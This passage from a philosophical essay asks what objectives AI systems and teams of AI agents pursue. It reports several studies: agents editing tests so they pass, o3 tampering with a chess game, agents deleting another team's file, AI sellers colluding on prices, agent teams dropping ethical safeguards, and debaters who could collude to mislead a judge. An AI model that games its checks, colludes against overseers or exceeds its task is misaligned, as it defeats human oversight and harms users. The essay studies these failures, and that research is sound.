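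The editors' decision as a group follows entirely from their judgments and the voting procedure, just as the recommender's choice follows from the actor and the critic. In both cases, no single part has the objective of the whole system.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says an agent that can act on goals must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Firms and nation states can meet these conditions even if their members disagree, and List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational agent better than any person does. The pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, although the workers cooperate and may share intentions.

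List attributes agency to a group only if doing so is indispensable for explaining its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues require less, only that their coarse model predict correctly. The actor-critic program meets their definition, although the detailed model already explains everything it does. List doesn't count strikers as a group agent, which fits Jørgensen and colleagues' example of the headline and picture programs, where a common goal wasn't enough to make the programs one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' approach has the advantage of specifying which changes an experimenter should make to test for agency.

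### Teams of AI agents

Developers now run language models in teams, where each model has its own role and instructions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. On ten consultancy tasks, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on adherence to ethical principles from Anthropic's published guidelines, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores.

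Another task was to build a news recommender that maximises views, using data in which false stories tend to be more popular. Single agents usually combined a language model's predictions with explicit safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines. Teams almost always left out such safeguards, and their recommenders promoted more false stories.

Transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for much of such a team's behaviour than an objective that its members lack. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that they didn't write into a task tended to disappear. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents who raised concerns, and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had built a more balanced system itself approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. These are failures to pass on a constraint, and they can produce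 the same proposal that a group intent on profit would make.

The ethics gap also varied between models. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy tasks but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Teamwork therefore doesn't always make ethics worse, but a good score for a single agent doesn't show that a team will also score well.

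Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that results like these can be described in two ways. Interaction may make each agent less aligned, or one can treat the whole swarm as an agent that is less aligned than its members. The second description is useful if a single utility function predicts how the group will respond to new conditions. Shen and colleagues compared teams with individuals under fixed conditions, so their results don't show whether one does. An experimenter could make accurate stories the more popular ones and see whether the team's recommender switches to them. The experimenter could then write the ethical constraint into every subtask and see whether the gap disappears.

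*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a stronger candidate for a collective objective, in a game where three to eight AI sellers set prices. Each seller paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still colluded by matching each other's prices on a public board.

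Whether the cartel acts as one profit-maximising agent depends on how it responds when conditions change. In an invented example, buyers purchase $30-p$ units at the lowest price $p$. A single owner would charge 20, whereas competition would push the price down to about 10. If the wholesale price then rises from 10 to 14, a single owner would charge 22. A cartel that also raises its price to 22 is behaving like a single owner, whereas one that stays at 20 is keeping to an old agreement.

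Agents can behave alike without sharing an objective. Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their project the same name. In another, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent the system 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, whereas agents trying to finish the group's jobs would be expected to do the opposite. When Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they sabotaged each other's work, although most of the newer models' runs ended in a truce.

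Groups may also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents some shared and some unshared facts about two options, with the shared facts favouring the worse one. After discussion, groups of most models chose the better option in only 17–36% of cases, whereas a single agent with all the facts chose it almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose it in about 85% of cases. An observer who inferred a group's goal from its choices could easily mistake poor information sharing for a preference for the worse option.

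Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. These effects did not grow in proportion to group size, so a test on five agents may not predict how fifty will behave.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring synergy, which is roughly the information in a group's joint behaviour that its members' separate behaviour doesn't contain. Synergy helps distinguish an integrated group from a loose collection, but it doesn't identify a goal. For example, two programs might each seem to choose by tossing a coin, yet always make opposite choices. Their joint behaviour has a pattern that neither shows alone, but they need not be pursuing any goal.

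The safety worry is that a group may lack a property that all its members have. Anderson cites a result that agents who individually accept human correction can form a group that doesn't. In debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate could fail in a similar way, because it breaks down if the two systems collude. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like their proposition could help rule out such collusion.

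The assurance would be limited. While the debaters are learning, their policies respond to each other, so the proposition doesn't apply. Once their weights are fixed, it may imply that the pair isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that the description includes every argument they exchange. But if the debaters learned to collude during training, their fixed policies could still collude and mislead the judge.

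## What a language model pursues, level by level

A language model that works alone can also seem to have several objectives. Suppose the checkout program of an online shop charges the wrong sales tax. The owner asks a language model to repair it, and gives the model access to the code and to a file of automatic tests. The model rewrites two lines, the tests pass, and customers pay the right tax. An observer could describe what the model was pursuing in at least four ways:

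- Likely text. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, and a correct repair is a likely continuation of the conversation.
- Reward. The developers then score the network's replies and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more common. Code that passed tests scored well.
- The aims of an assistant. The model describes itself as a helpful and honest assistant, and such an assistant would repair the program.
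- The owner's task. The model wanted the tax to be right because the owner asked for that.

### From prediction to reward

In the first stage of training, the network scores well if it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Writing $q$ for the network's probabilities, its average score is

$$E\big[\log q(\text{next token}\mid\text{text so far})\big]$$

If a phrase continues one way in 90% of documents and another way in 10%, the best prediction assigns those continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%. The score compares a prediction with the next token of an existing document. When the model writes its own reply, there is no such token, so the score doesn't determine what the model should write. The model would imitate documents if it chose each token as often as it occurs in them. An agent whose objective was to make its predictions come true might instead write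 the same word repeatedly, because repetition is easy to predict.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubt that "reduce training loss" (get a better score in training) describes a language model's psychology, though they mention it as an obvious candidate for the model's drive. They compare it with the claim that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

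In one common form of later training, developers reward replies but penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a reply $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, a policy $\pi$ scores

$$E_\pi[r(y)]-\lambda\,E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\Big]$$

and the policy with the highest score is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

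This is the Boltzmann form that MEG uses, except that it starts from the predictor's probabilities instead of equal ones. With $\lambda=0.25$, a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's weight by $e^4\approx55$. The table applies the formula to an easy repair and a hard one, with invented starting probabilities:

| Reply | Reward | Easy repair, before | Easy repair, after | Hard repair, before | Hard repair, after |
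|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | 20% | 89.1% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Edits the tests so that they pass | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 1% | 33.2% |
| Admits failure | 0 | 79% | 6.4% | 98.8% | 60.1% |

Repairing the program and editing the tests earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. In the easy case, the model's original predictions make repairs 20 times as common as edited tests, and training leaves that ratio unchanged.

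The trained policy is also what an ideal predictor would produce after training on documents with the new frequencies. An observer can therefore rewrite "seeks reward, under this penalty" exactly as "predicts text", as long as the text is no longer what people wrote. This rewriting succeeds too easily to tell us much. Any policy that gives every reply some probability is optimal for the reward $\lambda\log(\pi/q)$, which is the trivial fit to a model's own text in another form. (Real training also stops short of the optimum.)

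### Where the four candidates part

The other pairs depend on more specific conditions:

| Candidates | Can an observer rewrite one as the other? | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Likely text and reward | Yes, in the idealised case above, for reweighted text | On the documents people wrote |
| Likely text and the assistant's aims | In one direction, for text in which the assistant speaks | When the model writes a villain's lines in a story |
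| Likely text and the task | No. They coincide if conversations like this one usually contain a correct repair | When the code so far is full of beginners' mistakes, so that more are likely |
| Reward and the assistant's aims | No. They coincide while graders can distinguish good help from the appearance of it | When flattery scores well |
| Reward and the task | Only if the model can't change how the tests respond to its work | When the model can edit the tests |
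| The assistant's aims and the task | Only if the work affects the owner through the tax calculation alone | When the work has side effects |

If a helpful assistant's work can affect the owner only by making the tax right or wrong, then once that result is fixed, no other detail of the work affects anything the assistant cares about. "Make the tax right" is then exactly equivalent to "help the owner". This condition fails when the work has side effects. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent given the task of freeing space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It did what the instruction literally required, but few owners would want that.

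Reward and the task are at different points on a causal chain, since a correct repair causes the tests to pass. The tests have the same role as the recommender's subscription log. An observer can therefore restate a goal about the tax as a goal about test results, but only as long as the model can't edit the test file.

The gap between reward and the assistant's aims is narrower in character training, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the developers write down traits, and the model then generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Reward here directly measures agreement with the character. But the ranking still depends on what an answer looks like, so an answer that only sounds honest might rank as high as an honest one.

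The objective of producing likely text and the assistant's aims differ mainly in how finely they distinguish between outputs. When the network outputs the tokens of "I've fixed it", the assistant tells the owner that the repair is done. These are two descriptions of one event, and the second is coarser because it covers hundreds of wordings. Those wordings are about equally good for an honest assistant, but a predictor has to get their frequencies right. An observer who records only what the assistant told the owner will therefore miss much of what the network learned to do in pretraining.

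### The network and its characters

Role-play accounts build on this difference between the network and the assistant. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes an influential one, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. The paper suggests that the network likewise keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. On this account, any wish the chatbot expresses belongs to the character.

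Chatbots have since acquired much more definite personalities. The Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the network is writing. They conclude that developers should reason about the Assistant's psychology as they would about a person's, and include examples of admirable AI systems in the training data.

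This account gives reward a different part to play. A rewarded reply makes the characters who would have given it more likely. Suppose the network treats the Assistant as a careful programmer with probability 95% and as a corner-cutter with probability 5%. Careful programmers edit the tests in 1% of hard cases and corner-cutters in 60%. If training worked like an update on evidence, one rewarded edit would raise the probability of the corner-cutter to

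$$\frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.01}\approx0.76$$

The model should then cut corners on other tasks too, including unscored ones. A model that had only learned to seek reward would have no reason to cut corners on unscored tasks. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions for those tasks, but to the same prediction for the episode that earned the reward.

Anthropic's *assistant axis* study found some internal evidence for a distinct Assistant: in several open-weight models, a pattern of neural activity accompanies Assistant-like behaviour. The study also notes that personas can be unstable, and that a normally helpful model may start to encourage a user's delusions. The character is probably more definite in some developers' models than in others. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the major laboratories other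 than Anthropic put almost no effort into making the Assistant coherent. According to the essay, they specified the behaviour they wanted, such as being cheerful and never embarrassing the company, and left the network to infer what kind of person acts that way. If so, two models with similar rules could have quite different aims in situations the rules don't cover.

The philosopher David Chalmers draws the boundaries differently. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, whether or not it has real mental states. On this view, the shop owner is talking to one quasi-agent, which has a quasi-desire to get the tax right. A novelist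 using the same network at the same moment may be talking to another, which has a quasi-desire to write a convincing murder. The question of what "the model" wants would then have many answers.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to address the question. Lederman and Mahowald define this theory as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that the theory doesn't require consciousness and allows even very simple creatures to have desires.

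Under interpretationism, the four candidates compete as explanations. Suppose the model tells the owner, without being asked, that one of the tests is mistaken. "It wants to be helpful and honest" gives us reason to expect this, while "it wants the tests to pass" does not. "It wants to produce likely text" also fits, but only once we know which text is likely here, and to work that out we'd have to ask what a helpful assistant would say. The prediction account depends on the account of the character, so it seems less useful at this level, even if it describes well how the network came about.

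If an agent has a written memory, one could look for its desires there. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents in a simulated town, one of which was initially described as planning a Valentine's Day party. If desires are representations, the best candidate for the agent's desire is a sentence in its memory beginning "You desire that". But interpretationists would look at what the agent does, as would dispositionalists, who think desires are tendencies to act. On either view, an agent that has the sentence in its memory but never invites anyone probably doesn't want a party.

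Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words lack literal meaning because the model can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. If they are right, the assistant's sentences about its aims don't state anything. Their argument doesn't affect MEG and similar measures, because an objective in that sense only has to predict behaviour.

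### Why animals are easier

Smith and colleagues explain why it is harder to attribute goals to language models than to animals. They were trying to build test cases for a detector of strategic deception, which they define as trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a case as deception, one has to know what the system believes and wants.

Beliefs, desires and actions can be treated as a triad, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. A biologist can usually guess an animal's desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard with food in it, the dog probably doesn't know about the food. Researchers are unsure about both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, and many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

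The beliefs also change with the prompt. In one widely used test, a prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility beneath the White House after a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, said they were, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze as it answered. The test counts the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

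In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, although the same request almost always got it to drop the secret agent's identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this lasting effect. They infer that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, so its false answers were sincere.

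The changed-link test is harder to interpret for a language model. If the prompt says that clickers have stopped subscribing, the model may treat this as information or as the premise of a story. If it still recommends article A, it may be pursuing clicks, or it may be playing a recommender that pursues clicks. Asking the model to predict subscriptions doesn't settle which, because it can also make predictions within a story.

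Animals also act on the world in ways that can contradict their signals. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. Its owner can act plainly sceptical to see whether the dog is trying to fool them or has just learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. A chatbot's only actions are more words, so when it contradicts itself, neither statement obviously expresses its real belief. Smith and colleagues expect agents that write and run code may be better subjects.

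Stated preferences have the same weakness. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices from economics, including a simulated job search in which the model accepts or rejects offers. Some responses suggested preferences too inconsistent for any single utility function to produce. The researchers could also steer the models' preferences, though less reliably in the job search. *Do LLMs have desires*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a choice between two described outcomes gives the model no chance to work for either. It proposes telling the model that an outcome will follow if it performs well on a task, then checking whether it performs better for the outcomes it says it prefers. Extra effort would be better evidence of a desire than a choice is, though a model playing an eager character might also try harder.

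### Looking inside the network

Researchers might avoid these problems by reading the objective from the network itself, which Chalmers sets as an aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most research on the internals of networks looks for patterns of activity that represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers wants methods that identify attitudes to propositions, so that researchers can distinguish a system's belief that the tests pass from its desire for them to pass. Ideally, these methods would produce a "thought log" of all the system's relevant beliefs and desires over time. He considers existing methods promising but limited.

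Concepts are easier to identify in a model than its attitudes towards them, because the same pattern of activity can be involved in different attitudes. Arghal and colleagues could recover a goal's rough position from a model's activity, but the model might seek that position, avoid it or just track it. To find out which, researchers need to know how the rest of the network uses the information about position.

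Researchers can test this with causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) treats the network as the detailed causal model and a proposed algorithm as the coarse one. A central tool is the interchange intervention, in which researchers copy activity from one run of the network into another. If the algorithm correctly describes the network, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when they copy the corresponding variable between runs of the algorithm.

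Suppose an engineer gives a language model the recommender's job, with all the click and subscription rates in the prompt. A click-seeking algorithm compares the two click rates and ignores the rest. A subscription-seeking algorithm also uses the subscription rates of clickers and non-clickers. The test goes as follows:

1. The engineer runs the model with the original rates, and it picks A.
2. The engineer runs it with the rates after the pop-up (1% of clickers and 2% of non-clickers subscribe), and records the activity at the place that seems to hold these rates.
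3. The engineer runs it with the original rates again, but overwrites the activity at that place with the recorded activity.

With the new rates, the subscription-seeking algorithm predicts a switch to B and the click-seeking algorithm predicts A. This repeats the changed-link test, but changes the model's information about the link instead of the link itself. If the engineer has found the right place to intervene, a model that stays with A can't have overlooked the change. The engineer may not have found it, because copying activity at a single layer never changed the choices of Arghal and colleagues' model.

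A success doesn't identify a unique algorithm either. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the click rates, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the value of a click and of no click. The difference between the articles' expected utilities is

$$EU(A)-EU(B)=(s_A-s_B)(r_1-r_0)$$

One network could calculate each option's expected utility and pick the option with the higher value. Another could determine whether A draws more clicks and whether clicks increase subscriptions, and pick A if both are true or both are false. Except in ties, the two networks make the same choice whatever the rates are, but only the first contains a number for expected subscriptions. The second could be mistaken for a system that seeks clicks on some days and avoids them on others.

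Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their networks computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. One function was "exactly one of the two inputs is true", which is the matching rule with its answer reversed. Several algorithms passed the causal test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. The researchers suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

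Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more drastic result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A test of this kind needs a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Language models with random weights couldn't do this task at all, but they got a perfect score on the test because the complicated map performed the computation that the test attributed to the network.

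Most researchers allow only linear maps, which makes the test hard to pass by accident. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not be true of something as diffuse as an objective. Without any restriction, a map can be found to fit whatever happens inside the network, just as a utility function can be written that rewards a system for whatever it does. In both cases, the fit is informative only if the observer limits the candidates beforehand.

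*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on the internal structure of agents, sets a stricter standard. It counts a system as mechanistically goal-directed roughly if we can separate a goal from a process that pursues it. The network that calculates expected utilities might qualify, but the matching network has no separate goal. A reader's comment on the essay points out that different mechanisms usually behave the same way only in the situations tested, which is true of these two networks. If B has the persuasive headline that wins subscribers without a click, the expected-utility network switches to B, provided it keeps separate rates for each article. The matching network stays with A because A draws more clicks and clicks still help.

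Smith and colleagues describe how a chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece exposes an attack by another. An opponent can rely on this pattern, but the program may contain no feature for discovered attacks, because the search produces each one separately. A language model's objective could likewise be a regularity in its choices with no single component behind it.

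Internal evidence therefore seems most useful alongside behavioural evidence. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues for this, against a method that would classify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention from its function in the network. An interchange intervention already combines the two kinds of evidence, since the engineer changes something inside the model and then observes its behaviour.

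### What a cheating rate measures

How often a model cheats on its tasks may not be enough to show whether it wants high scores or wants to do the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models.

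Two models with the same cheating rate could be pursuing different things, because the rate combines several kinds of behaviour. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. Tampering with the scorer fits the pursuit of reward. Deleting another team's file fits the single-minded pursuit of the owner's task, and a reward-seeker would have deleted the file only if it expected that to score well.

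An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model has a rate of 4% if it always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. In the first case, something specific triggers the cheating, and an experimenter could vary the scenario to find out what. The second case looks more like occasional lapses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the average alone is consistent with either pattern.

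Difficulty also affects how often cheating occurs. In the table of repairs, the same reward and the same initial tendency to edit the tests led to cheating in 4.5% of easy cases and 33.2% of hard ones. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an extreme case, in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they had no hope of beating fairly, so they could only cheat or lose. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. The high rate for o3 shows that it didn't give much weight to the unstated rule against tampering, but it doesn't show how often o3 would cheat in a game it could win fairly.

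All the models in Gray Swan's tracker face the same scenarios, so the tasks alone can't explain the wide gap between them. Differences in ability don't seem to be the main explanation either, though weaker models might cheat more because they find the honest route harder. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model tried to cheat in some of the hacking tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task, but the rate showed no clear trend with ability. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, matter a great deal.

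Some cheating may come from misunderstanding the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When it asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it. The models' written reasoning frequently didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Those cases are stronger evidence about its priorities, because ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the choice.

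Even then, the model may not be pursuing a score. Smith and colleagues think that when current models alter tests to make them pass, this is probably closer to a reflex than a strategy. Training may have reinforced the habit of editing failing tests without giving the model any view about what the edits achieve. This is the same problem as with the dog at the door, and similar experiments can help. If the model keeps editing tests when it has good reason to believe no one will run or read them, it isn't doing so for the score. If it stops as soon as the owner says that only the tax matters, it had probably read "make the tests pass" too literally.

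*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes experiments like these easier to run. It plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one, without human or model judges. Efroni varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut. This distinguishes a model that avoids only the shortcuts it was told about from one that also avoids unmentioned ones. Avoiding unmentioned shortcuts would be better evidence that the model is pursuing the purpose of the task.

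Low rates of shortcut-taking should be interpreted with the same care. A model with a rate of 0.8% may aim to do the work properly, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of shortcut that testers look for. It could also be a reward-seeker that expects to be caught. A low rate does rule out a model that takes every shortcut it finds, whatever the risk of detection, and that may be enough for someone choosing a model to repair a checkout program.

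Reports from ordinary use suggest that test scores capture only part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. An overeager agent does more than the user wanted, which is a gap between the task and the user's wider interests and involves no score. The complaints are unverified, and reward hacking may be more common than its share suggests, because users will notice a missing folder sooner than a test that passes for the wrong reason.

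## Whether there is a fact about which objective an agent has

Even a much better cheating test might not settle whether a language model wants high scores or good work. It is natural to assume that the model has one objective and that observers only lack the evidence to identify it. But there may be nothing to identify. The argument for this view has two premises, stated here for the recommender that always shows article A:

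1. Pursuing clicks and pursuing subscriptions lead to the same choices in every relevant situation.
2. Only behaviour can make it true that a program has a particular objective.

The conclusion is that no fact determines whether the program pursues clicks or subscriptions. If the argument is sound, the question of which it really pursues has no answer, rather than an answer nobody can find.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief that imply different answers to this question. Realists think that whether someone has a certain belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal matter about which observers make educated guesses. Interpretationists think it is more like whether someone has style or talent. A doctor can miss an infection that causes no symptoms, but it is hard to see how someone could have a style that never showed in anything they did or would do.

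### Situations that never arise

The argument depends on what counts as a relevant situation. If only the situations seen so far count, clicks and subscriptions do lead to the same choices, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two could still come apart tomorrow. If every possible situation counts, the premise is false. After the pop-up that stopped clickers from subscribing, a well-informed subscription-seeker shows B and a click-seeker shows A. (Objectives that differ only in their units, such as a utility function and the same function doubled, do agree everywhere.)

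In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) thinks that what an animal thinks and wants depends on how it behaves in actual environments and would behave in possible ones, so on his view situations that never arise must count. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a preference for subscriptions could be the same sort of disposition.

Bennett's example is a monkey that gives an alarm call. It may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If climbing is the only thing they do in response, both descriptions fit. But if the monkeys can use the information in several ways, and the caller calls whenever any of these uses is possible, then the cases have the information about the leopard in common, not the climbing.

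An agent's dispositions may still not settle which objective it has, because what it would do can depend on whether it is retrained. After the pop-up, the recommender would move to B with retraining but might stay with A without it.

### An agent that may be choosing badly

So far we have assumed that the program chooses well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split the explanation of a policy into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

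They then suppose that an observer already knows what the agent does in every state, so that further observation can't help. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Here are five explanations of the recommender's preference for A:

| How the program chooses | What it values |
|---|---|
| It picks the best article by its own standards | Subscriptions |
| It picks the worst article by its own standards | The absence of subscriptions |
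| It shows A whatever it values | Nothing |
| It picks the act with the highest immediate reward | Showing A |
| It picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | Not showing A |

Changing the link between clicks and subscriptions doesn't separate the first two. A program that always picks the worst action by an objective that penalises subscriptions also switches to B after the pop-up. The other three can also match any policy, provided the last two are defined to reward or penalise whatever the program does in each situation. So the premise that rival objectives can agree everywhere is true if the observer knows nothing about how well the agent chooses.

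The observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function, which matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about loss, the gap between the best possible result and the result achieved. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. The helper can't rule out that the agent has this reward function.

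Bennett considers it true by the meaning of the words that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants, at least without evidence to the contrary. On this view, the reversed explanation, in which a program that unfailingly wins subscriptions "hates" them, misuses the word "hate" rather than describing a rival possibility. That seems right for a recommender, but it helps less with people, who sometimes fail to act on what they want. Someone who smokes every day and says they want to stop may want to stop and lack self-control, or may prefer smoking and say otherwise out of embarrassment.

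### Simplicity

Perhaps the observer should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Take any planner $p$ and reward function $R$ that together produce the policy $\pi$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, and this step needs only a few extra lines of code. Going the other way, a few lines turn the policy into a trivial explanation such as "it values doing what it does", written $(p',R')$. Therefore

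$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1,\qquad K(p',R')\le K(\pi)+c_2$$

and, combining the two,

$$K(p',R')\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

No sensible explanation can be simpler than the trivial one by more than a small constant. The reversed explanation is also about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. (All this assumes a programming language in which operations such as "reverse the sign" are short.)

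Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person would be much longer than the trivial one. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences must specify how far each such price departs from what the person really wants. People disagree about what is rational, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions, so this information doesn't seem to be in the policy itself. This last claim is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove.

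The trivial explanation, that an agent values doing exactly what it does, may also differ less from a substantive explanation than it seems to. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a chess player's moves searches for moves that lead to checkmate. Then the shortest way to write "it values making exactly these moves" as code contains the same search, including the test for checkmate. Someone who read that code would still learn that checkmate is central to the player's choices, even though the stated objective doesn't mention it.

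Orseau and colleagues use simplicity to distinguish systems that pursue goals from devices that just respond to inputs. In the general version of their method, a device whose description takes $\ell$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. They can weight reward functions the same way. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short.

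Here too the trivial description is available, because a device can contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that planner to the description. If the planner takes 400 bits, the agent hypothesis can never gain more than about 400 bits over the device hypothesis, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues mention an alternative prior that also counts computing time, which greatly weakens this equivalence.

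Their method does not determine whether an agent seeks an outcome or avoids it, either. It averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, including that of an agent that always errs. With only two articles to choose from, ten showings of A therefore have a probability of 1/11 whether the program seeks subscriptions or avoids them. This ambiguity didn't arise in their balloon experiments because the list of goals didn't include avoiding a balloon. Simplicity can rank the goals on a list, but the list itself has to be chosen on other grounds.

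Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. They also argue that observation alone can't supply them, and compare this to David Hume's point that statements about what is never imply a statement about what ought to be. However, some evidence does bear on how well an agent chooses. For example, engineers who watched the recommender improve during training know what it improved at.

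### Looking inside

A realist rejects the premise that only behaviour counts. Suppose one recommender tallies the clicks on each article and shows the article with the higher tally, while another does the same with subscriptions. As long as article A leads on both tallies, both programs always show A, and no reader could tell them apart, but an engineer who inspected their code could.

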